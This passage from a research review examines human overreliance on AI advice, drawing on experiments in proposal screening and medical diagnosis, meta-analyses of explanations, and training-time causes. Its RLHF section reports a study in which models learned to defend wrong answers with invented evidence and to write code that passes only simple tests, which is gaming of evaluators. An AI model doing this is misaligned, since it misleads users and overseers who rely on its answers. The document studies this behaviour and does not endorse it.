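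Overreliance is harder to measure in realistic tasks, because the right answer can be unknown. An experimenter can pick mazes with known exits, but nobody can be certain which health start-up deserves support. It is also unacceptable to plant errors that could harm real patients. Most studies of professionals therefore give trained people realistic cases in a special session. These sessions capture expertise and sometimes workload, but hardly ever the accountability of real work.

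### Screening proposals for a competition

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested whether written rationales help people screen real proposals. In the study, 228 people made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject 48 proposals from a health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social enterprises. They decided with no AI advice, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

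An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes the working conditions. Each proposal had a countdown of two and a half minutes. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words on each of five criteria, which most people would have needed around four minutes to read. Screeners could hardly have checked these rationales against the proposal as well. They received a flat payment or course credit, so they had no financial reason to try harder. Even screeners without AI advice could open an AI-written summary of the proposal.

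MIT Solve's screeners regard three of the criteria as objective: whether the project has at least a prototype, addresses the competition's question and uses technology. The other two are matters of opinion: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to send to an outside reviewer. The table shows the share of proposals that people rejected, calculated from the earlier version's results.

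| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI advice | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Recommendations without rationales moved people's decisions towards the AI's in every row. Adding rationales had a clear further effect only in the last row (p = 0.006). Overall, people rejected 32% of proposals without AI advice, 38% with recommendations and 43% with rationales.

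This fits the argument from verification. A screener can look for a prototype in the application whether or not the AI explains its recommendation. But when GPT-4 rates a proposal as not good enough, the screener has nothing to look up and may accept the rating because the explanation is fluent.

The team's findings on whether the extra rejections improved the selection have changed between versions. In the earlier version, people who saw bare recommendations chose better proposals than either of the other groups. The 2025 version reports that both AI groups did better than people screening unaided. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only bare recommendations improved decisions, and rationales substantially increased the number of promising proposals that people rejected. None of the versions found that rationales led to better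 decisions than recommendations alone.

### An expert panel as the standard of correctness

"Promising" here means that a panel of experts thought the proposal should advance. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the technology company Okoone. Such a small panel is a weak basis for calling a decision wrong, since one changed vote could turn a correct rejection into an error.

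Random mistakes by the panel would mostly make differences between the conditions harder to detect, because people in all three judged the same proposals. A consistent bias would be more serious. MIT Solve normally rejects about half of its entries at this stage. To match that rate, the researchers had GPT-4 pass a proposal only if it scored at least 75% on every criterion, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 proposals. If the panel judged each proposal on its merits, without a quota, some of the rejections needed to match MIT Solve's usual rate would count as errors.

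People who reject more proposals will also wrongly reject more good ones. Suppose half of 100 proposals deserve to advance, and people reject five more at random. On average, they reject 2.5 more good proposals and 2.5 more weak ones, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. According to Okoone, rationales reduced the number of weak proposals that people passed. The rationales may therefore have made screeners stricter (a higher c, if passing counts as acceptance) rather than less able to tell good proposals from weak ones (a lower d′).

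Following the proposals for several years would give a better standard, but only for those that advanced, because a rejected team that later fails might have succeeded with MIT Solve's money and advice.

### Medical students and explained diagnoses

Teaching cases in medicine avoid this problem because they come with a diagnosis. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China 15 such cases each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The AI was right in 73.4% of cases. Some students saw only its advice, while others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis.

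Students earned money according to

2 − Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability they gave to diagnosis i, and xᵢ is 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for the others. Under this rule, people maximise their expected pay by stating what they really believe. More accurate answers also earned larger donations for patients, a modest substitute for responsibility towards them.

"Accuracy" in this study means the probability a student assigned to the right diagnosis. According to the paper's abstract, explanations raised it by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The effect depended heavily on what the student thought at first.

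| Student's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Final accuracy, advice only | Final accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations did the most harm to students who had been right when the AI was wrong. Before seeing any advice, these students gave the right diagnosis a probability of 79.9%. A wrong answer without an explanation was enough to reduce this to 35.7%, and an explanation took away another 14.4 points. Most of the damage therefore came from the answer itself. (The paper's introduction attributes the 14.4-point loss to students who were unsure, but the detailed results show that it belongs to those whose first diagnosis was right.)

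Khanna and colleagues also inferred how accurate students thought the AI was. By Bayes' rule, a student who gives a diagnosis a 5% chance should raise it to about 37% when an AI with 73.4% accuracy recommends it. A student who raises it further is treating the AI as more accurate than it is. When the AI was wrong, students acted as if its accuracy were 75.8% without explanations and 79.2% with them. When it was right, the figures were 83.9% and 88.2%. Explanations made the AI seem more accurate by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong, so they did little to warn students about its errors.

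The paper also concludes that explanations made students worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. It measures this by the difference between how far students moved their probabilities after right advice and after wrong advice. The evidence is unclear because this difference fell according to the text but rose according to the note under the results.

### When explanations raise average accuracy

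Let g be the gain from explanations when the AI is right, h the loss when it is wrong, and p the share of cases in which it is right. Explanations raise average accuracy when

p × g > (1 − p) × h, or p > h/(g + h)

With the abstract's figures, explanations break even when the AI is right 4.6/(4.3 + 4.6) = 52% of the time. Above that accuracy, they would help on average, even though they would make people trust the AI's wrong answers more.

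The paper gives three different sets of figures for this result, so the exact break-even point is uncertain.

| Source in the paper | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Break-even | Average change at 73.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 4.3 | 4.6 | 52% | +1.9 |
| Main results table | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% | +3.3 |
| Text of the results | 6.0 | 4.4 | 42% | +3.2 |

Khanna and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.2 points, which agrees with the lower two rows but not with the abstract. Chance adds more uncertainty than these discrepancies do. The break-even is about 19% if the most favourable ends of the confidence intervals in the main table are combined, and about 62% if the least favourable ends are.

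Even the highest of these figures is below the AI's actual accuracy, so explanations probably helped these students on average. They did so by bringing students closer to accepting every AI answer. Based on the main table's figures, average accuracy was about 68% with advice alone and 71% with explanations. A student who always put all 100 points on the AI's answer would have scored 73.4%.

These break-even points assume that gains and losses matter equally. With the abstract's figures and an AI that is right 73.4% of the time, explanations stop being worthwhile once losing a point matters more than about 2.6 times as much as gaining one.

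A break-even based on the AI's overall accuracy also doesn't show where explanations matter. They barely changed anything when the student and the AI were both right. Explanations added 13.8 points when only the AI was right and removed 14.4 when only the student was right. So in those disagreements, explanations help on average only if the AI is right more than 51% of the time. This condition is much harder to meet with skilled users, because the AI will be wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it.

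Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. They estimate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them. They calculated this figure without testing such an interface with students, and it depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong.

Showing the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem either. Some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, accuracy was 18.2% for students who saw probabilities and 10.4% for those who saw a single diagnosis. Adding an explanation reduced accuracy to 11.6% and 7.3% respectively. The probabilities still helped somewhat, but the explanation removed much of their benefit.

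### Clinicians with a deliberately biased AI

Students may have deferred to the AI because they had little experience. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible.

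The clinicians first diagnosed two cases without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in three others. One of the biases made the model predict pneumonia whenever a patient was at least 80 years old. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| AI shown | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% interval |
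|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from the biased model. They reduced the loss by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They also did not clearly make things worse, as written reasons did for the students in Khanna and colleagues' study. A highlighted area of an X-ray contains no argument, which may make it less persuasive than a paragraph about symptoms. Highlights on areas irrelevant to the disease could also have alerted clinicians to the bias, but few seem to have concluded that the model was biased.

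Bad advice lowered these clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as good advice raised it. If the biased model supplied more than about one in five predictions, they would do better without AI. With explanations, the limit would be about one in three, although the experiment was too small to establish that explanations raise it. The clinicians worked from written cases, with no patient to examine and no colleague to ask, so the loss of accuracy in a hospital could be smaller.

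The results were worse for beginners in a more recent trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which randomised 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. This doesn't refute the break-even calculation, because a trial of this size could easily miss a real gain of several points. If correct explanations truly added nothing, though, no AI that ever erred would be accurate enough to justify showing them. Students who saw misleading explanations were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they couldn't use their confidence to judge when to ask for help.

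### Novices and experts

Lane and colleagues found little sign that experts gain more than non-experts from an explanation, even though experts might be expected to notice when it is wrong. Rationales had a similar effect on both groups when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal. When it recommended passing a proposal and gave reasons, the non-experts followed it more readily.

The 72 "experts" in this experiment were people with ties to MIT Solve, including staff, reviewers and sponsors, who didn't necessarily know much about health care. The other 156 participants were students and recent graduates, so Wright's description of all 228 as experienced evaluators is wrong. Familiarity with the organisation didn't protect people from persuasive rationales, but the comparison can't show whether specialist knowledge would.

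Khanna and colleagues divided their students into four groups by how accurate the students were before seeing the AI's advice. The last column gives the result of the break-even formula.

| Accuracy before advice | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 5.2 | 2.6 | 33% |
| Second quarter | 9.0 | 4.6 | 34% |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 5.2 | 55% |
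| Highest quarter | 4.2 | 10.0 | 70% |

The better the students were, the more accurate the AI had to be for explanations to help them. This is partly because weaker students had less accuracy to lose when the AI was wrong. In those cases, without explanations, only 9.2% of the weakest students' final diagnoses were correct, compared with 25.5% of the strongest students'.

The paper reports that explanations made the strongest quarter of students worse off by 2.0 points on average. But the gains and losses it reports imply an improvement of about 0.4 points with an AI that is right 73% of the time. In a finer breakdown, the same calculation suggests a small loss among students who were accurate but unsure of themselves. Explanations helped them by 3.6 points when the AI was right and hurt them by 12.4 when it was wrong, because they trusted their own judgement too little to resist a persuasive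 argument.

All of them were still students, and no study described here gives the same advice and explanations to both beginners and specialists with decades of practice. Qualifications may offer limited protection against overreliance, since the clinicians in the earlier emergency-response experiment followed biased recommendations much as laypeople did. An interface that makes experts more likely to abandon their own answers undermines their main advantage over beginners.

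### What is known from products in use

After the screening experiment, MIT Solve built an AI tool for its own competitions, which it describes in *Did AI Get It Right?* The tool passes clear cases, rejects clear failures and sends the rest to staff, so they don't have to review every recommendation. Staff audited 80 of its automatic decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the AI had passed a proposal that staff would have rejected. In the other two, it had rejected a proposal that staff had passed, but on a second look staff decided that the AI had been right about one of them.

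The AI's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. In 53% of the cases where staff and the AI both rejected a proposal, staff thought at least one of the AI's stated reasons was wrong. They considered 63% of its written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. A reviewer who overturned every decision with a faulty reason would therefore overturn many correct ones. Fok and Weld had warned of this kind of failure.

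The audit measured the AI's accuracy but not how people behaved when using it, so it can't show whether staff would have caught its mistakes during ordinary screening or whether changing the interface would have helped.

There is also little public evidence on how often users of real products open explanations or sources. In the experiments already described, people often ignored linked sources but usually opened documents inside the interface. Outside an experiment, they may have other motives for not looking. In Alex Chan's study of loan decisions, as summarised by the HBS AI Institute, people were glad to use AI predictions but avoided explanations when these could reveal a conflict between profit and fairness.

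Companies could look for overreliance in records of what users do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 77 people, mostly young adults recruited from two universities. Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible errors into the chatbot's answers. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

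People who adopted few of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit text after pasting it. Those who adopted many often skipped that reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but accepted the error anyway. A product that counted follow-up questions as a sign of careful checking would misclassify these users.

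These patterns are correlations from one laboratory study in which the researchers knew where the errors were. Developers of a real product usually don't know this. Copying an answer without reading it leaves the same record whether the answer is right or wrong, so developers can detect careless reliance from logs but need other evidence to detect overreliance.

The mouse data from the screening experiment show that such records can be ambiguous, since more activity can mean that someone is questioning the advice or looking for a reason to agree. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, relative to the pattern without AI. When it rejected a proposal on subjective grounds without a rationale, those who clicked more were more likely to go along with it.

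Agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, make overreliance harder to prevent because there may be no single answer to accept or reject. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that uses agents. It describes people setting an agent's task and permissions in advance, watching it work and reconstructing afterwards what it did. Each practice has limits, partly because agents act quickly and a small mistake can spread across several systems. The fieldwork doesn't compare error rates under different interfaces.

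No published study appears to have randomly assigned users of a deployed product to an explanation, a debate or a forcing design and then measured how much right and wrong advice they accepted. A company could run such a study by varying the interface at random and having specialists check a sample of outputs after users had acted on them. The main obstacle is the amount of checking. Detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 50% with 80% power takes about 385 wrong outputs in each group, even if every decision comes from a different person. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the specialists would have to check about 7,700 outputs per group to find that many, and the number grows as the AI improves.

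## What the meta-analyses show

Most experiments on explanations had too few participants to detect a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to get a more precise average. Because they use different tasks and scores, the analyst first converts each result to a standardised effect size:

g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation of individual scores

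By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, which is plausible when each person makes about 20 decisions, an effect of 0.09 means a gain of one point in accuracy and an effect of 0.52 a gain of nearly six. The analyst then averages the effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between experiments and estimates its average. The statistic I² gives the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain.

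### Explanations compared with AI advice alone

The most thorough analysis of explanations is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people chose between set options, and different people took part in each condition. The explanations showed which features influenced the AI's answer, gave similar examples or described what would change the answer. We can therefore learn little from these results about rationales written by language models.

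People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support (effect size 0.52, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,589 participants). They did only slightly better than people who had AI advice alone (effect size 0.09, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants), so most of the benefit evidently came from the advice itself.

Results varied widely between studies in the first comparison (I² = 86%) and moderately in the second (I² = 50%). Removing five unusual results from the second comparison lowered its I² to 15% and left the average effect almost unchanged, at 0.10.

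Haag also rated each study's risk of bias using a standard checklist for randomised trials. Common problems were that researchers did not describe how they had assigned people to groups, or that they excluded many participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Explained AI against no support | Explained AI against AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 (0.34 to 0.91) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.81) | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
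| High | no studies | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

In the second comparison, weaker studies tended to report larger benefits (p = 0.02 for the difference between groups). Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The first comparison shows no such pattern. The middle estimate in the last column is less certain than Haag suggests, because Haag calls it significant (p = 0.02) but reports an interval that includes zero. "Low risk" is also a fairly generous label, because Haag gave it to studies whose only problem was the lack of a preregistered plan.

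The three types of explanation did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). The effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The evidence is too weak to support Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The interval runs from −0.14 to 0.27 for examples and from −0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals, so either could noticeably help or harm performance.

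These categories also describe an explanation's form, not whether it lets people check the answer. Haag wanted to examine the explanations' validity and the AI's accuracy, but too few studies reported these measures or the measures varied too little.

An earlier analysis of only nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found similar average effects: 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) compared with no support, and 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) compared with AI advice alone. Some articles appear in both analyses, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

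The two meta-analyses also define an explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a displayed confidence score as an explanation, so they had no "AI alone" group to use from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which the comparison group saw the AI's confidence. Haag's "AI alone" groups include some that saw confidence scores.

Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. For explanations compared with AI advice alone, the interval was −0.59 to 0.74. With the standard deviation assumed above, adding explanations in a new setting could lower accuracy by more than six points or raise it by about eight.

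### People with AI compared with the better of the two

In a broader analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI achieve complementarity. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results apply closely to advice.

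The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
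| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why people added so little in the hotel-review experiments.

Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference:

| What people saw | Number of effects | Against the better of the two | Against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
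| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| AI's confidence | 101 | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| No confidence | 269 | −0.29 | 0.66 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers put less emphasis on both. This recommendation goes further than the evidence supports, because many of these comparisons are between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. For explanations, Haag's method is more reliable because it compares groups within the same experiment.

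Explanations may work better when people also find out the right answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same 370 effects after recording features such as whether participants received this feedback. It identifies combining explanations with feedback as a promising way to achieve complementarity. Bansal and colleagues' book-review experiment fits this idea, since participants who received feedback apparently learned to discount the AI's obvious mistakes.

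Experiments with generative AI show a similar overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results, and pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 effects that also had a result for AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

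This time, explanations were associated with a larger advantage over people working alone (p = 0.002). But the analysis tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. An advantage over people working alone doesn't show that participants became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

### How average accuracy hides overreliance

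All of these analyses pool task performance, which can improve while overreliance gets worse. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time in a two-option task, and researchers test two explanations.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 45% | 75% |
| Explanation B | 82.5% | 55% | 75% |

A meta-analysis of accuracy would show the same gain for A and B, about 0.09 if the standard deviation is 11 points, although A reduces overreliance and B increases it. Haag's average could come from explanations like A, like B or a mixture. The result of Mishra and colleagues' car-pricing experiment looked more like B.

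The average also depends on how often the AI is wrong in the experiment. If the AI in the example were right only half the time, A would raise accuracy by 2.5 points and B would lower it by 1.25. Experimenters often use a higher share of wrong advice than a good product would give, to observe enough errors.

Berger and colleagues came closest to pooling data on reliance itself. Besides the ten datasets described earlier, they analysed 16 conditions labelled as explainable AI, with more than 50,000 decisions by 1,423 people. They found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or readiness to accept advice. But the 16 conditions came from only three earlier studies, and in three of the conditions people saw an explanation without the AI's answer.

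Their own proposal, the simulated procedure in which a second person settles disagreements with the AI, was 4.5 points more accurate across the ten datasets than showing people the AI's advice. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, so it would be a good choice for maximising right answers but a poor one for catching the AI's errors. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

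Findings about trust can't replace these missing results, because people may trust an explained system more without getting better at telling when it is wrong. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

### Why overreliance results are hard to pool

Researchers do not agree on what to count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 studies by three approaches:

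- The traditional approach, in ten studies, counts every final answer that matches wrong advice.
- The appropriateness approach, also in ten, comes from the two-part measure by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues. It counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's and one of them was right.
- The dominance approach, in two, asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision, and gives each combination of first answer, advice and final answer its own label.

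The choice of approach can change the result a lot. Suppose someone receives wrong advice in 20 two-option cases. Before seeing it, they have the same wrong answer as the AI in eight cases and the right answer in 12. After seeing it, they keep the eight wrong answers and switch to the AI's answer in three of the other 12. The traditional approach counts all 11 wrong final answers out of 20 cases, so the overreliance rate is 55%. The appropriateness approach counts only the three switches out of the 12 cases where the person was right at first, so the rate is 25%. Averaging rates from studies that use different approaches would be meaningless, and an analyst can't convert one rate to the other without the person's first answers.

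Many papers also report reliance incompletely. Of the 22 studies, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported overreliance but not under-reliance. The most common measure was final accuracy, which 16 studies reported.

A pooled overreliance rate would also be hard to interpret because in 20 of the studies, people answered before they saw the advice. Researchers need that first answer to calculate the appropriateness measure, but answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The pooled rate would mostly describe people who had already used one of the interventions, and might not apply to an assistant that gives its answer immediately. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, so we would learn little about professionals by pooling them.

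### A benchmark based on decision theory

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* offers a common scale. It looks at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and treats the final decision as a choice between the two. The scale uses four scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers.
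- Rₘ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to accept the AI's answer as often as the participant did.
- B is the participant's actual score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. The framework divides the participant's shortfall by this amount:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

For example, a participant and an AI might disagree on 100 cases in a two-option task. The AI is right 90% of the time in 50 familiar cases and 30% of the time in 50 unusual ones. Always following the AI gives 45 + 15 = 60 right answers (R₀). Following it only in the familiar cases gives 45 + 35 = 80 (R). If the participant accepts the AI's answer in 45 familiar cases and 25 unusual ones, they get 66 right on average (B). An ideal decision-maker who also had to accept 70 answers would accept all 50 in the familiar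 cases and 20 in the unusual ones, and get 72 right (Rₘ).

The participant therefore loses 8/20 = 40% of the possible gain by accepting too many answers and 6/20 = 30% by accepting the wrong ones. The remaining 30% is their actual gain over always following the AI. A warning that made them more suspicious could recover some of the first loss, but recovering the second would require a better way to tell which answers to accept.

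Applying the framework to the law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows more precisely than accuracy does why people fell short of an ideal decision-maker. They accepted the AI's answer more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall came from accepting it in the wrong cases, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. Such an experiment can hardly show complementarity with any interface.

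The benchmark defines overreliance as accepting the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would, so someone can accept a wrong answer without overrelying if the AI was more likely to be right than they were. R is difficult to estimate when every case is a different text. The main analysis assumed that the ideal decision-maker could know the observed outcomes, which overstates how well anyone could do, although a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. When R is close to R₀, dividing by their difference greatly magnifies small errors, which would make results from tasks like Lai and Tan's hard to pool.

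### Interventions with too few studies

Most interventions other than explanations do not yet have enough studies to pool. According to Haag, recommendations for the minimum number of studies in a meta-analysis range from two to ten. Raees and Papangelis list one study of cognitive forcing and two of second opinions in which appropriate reliance improved. Their review covers only peer-reviewed papers with particular measures, so it misses some later experiments, but those differ too much in design to give a useful average.

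The evidence on dissenting explanations from a second model comes mainly from one hotel-review experiment by Reingold and colleagues. A few small tests of evaluative AI gave conflicting results. More experiments have studied debate with human judges, but some compare it with consultancy and others with no arguments. Only two of them reported enough to work out how often judges accepted right and wrong answers. Researchers have tested explanations that people can fully verify mostly on puzzles such as mazes and shortest paths, and linked sources in only a handful of experiments, each with a different interface.

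## Training-time remedies and how they compare

Explanations, debates and delays don't change the model, so it still makes the same mistakes in the same confident tone, and users have to make an effort to catch them at every decision. A developer can apply a training-time remedy once and improve every later answer, but training is also one of the causes of overreliance.

### How training can make wrong answers more convincing

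Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score well with the second.The symbols from the accuracy formula show how this can teach a model to sound right without becoming more accurate. If raters approve every answer they would accept, the share of answers they approve is

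approval = p·a + (1 − p)·o

In a two-option task, users' accuracy is p·a + (1 − p)(1 − o). Overreliance therefore lowers accuracy but raises approval. The table starts from a model with p = 60%, a = 80% and o = 40%.

| | Answers approved | Accuracy of people using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 64% | 72% |
| Model is right more often (p = 65%) | 66% | 73% |
| Wrong answers are more convincing (o = 50%) | 68% | 68% |

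Training for approval favours the last row, which is the worst for users. Each extra point of model accuracy raises approval by only a − o points, or 0.4 in this example. If raters accept right and wrong answers equally often, the model gets no reward for being right. In practice, raters usually compare two answers instead of approving one, but the same problem arises if they choose the more convincing answer.

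*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect with ordinary training methods. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 programming students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

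| | Questions, reward based on ratings of arguments | Questions, reward based on general chat preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Overreliance rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The overreliance rates cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, although they earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for an incorrect one.

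The models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. For programming tasks, the researchers had rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only a few simple tests. The trained model more often wrote incorrect code that passed such tests, and its code was harder to read. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did no better than chance on these models.

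The models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. The study shows that ordinary training can increase overreliance, but it does not measure the size of this effect in current products.

Raters' preferences also affect a model's tone. Ibrahim and colleagues report that people often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models from 2024 to answer exam questions and include a phrase showing how certain they were. When GPT-4o used its strongest phrases, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% of the time in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. It was slightly more accurate with strong phrases than with weaker ones. Two Llama models were about equally accurate whichever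 phrases they used.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o wrong when it used strong phrases | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
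| People relied on strong phrases | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The models expressed doubt most often in Japanese, but this gave users little protection because participants were more willing to rely on expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues describe the last row as the probability that someone relies on a wrong, strongly worded answer. That description assumes that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones, which the experiment couldn't test because participants never saw an answer.

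People also tend to rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is", even more than on strongly worded ones, and models rarely express doubt unless asked. Training would therefore have to teach a model to express doubt where it is justified, not just to avoid words like "definitely".

### Matching stated confidence to accuracy

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration alone doesn't help users find errors. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which 20 answers are wrong.

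A second model might state 95% confidence on 70 questions and 45% on the other 30. It is just as accurate and well calibrated (66.5 + 13.5 = 80 right answers), but its confidence can help people decide which answers to accept. Someone who would get 60% of the questions right alone could accept the 70 confident answers and work out the other 30 themselves. They would get 84.5 right on average, compared with 80 if they accepted everything.

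Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models to sound confident only when they were right. Their method has four steps:

1. A "speaker" model writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions.
2. Software deletes the answer itself from each response, and a "listener" model decides from the remaining text whether it would accept the answer.
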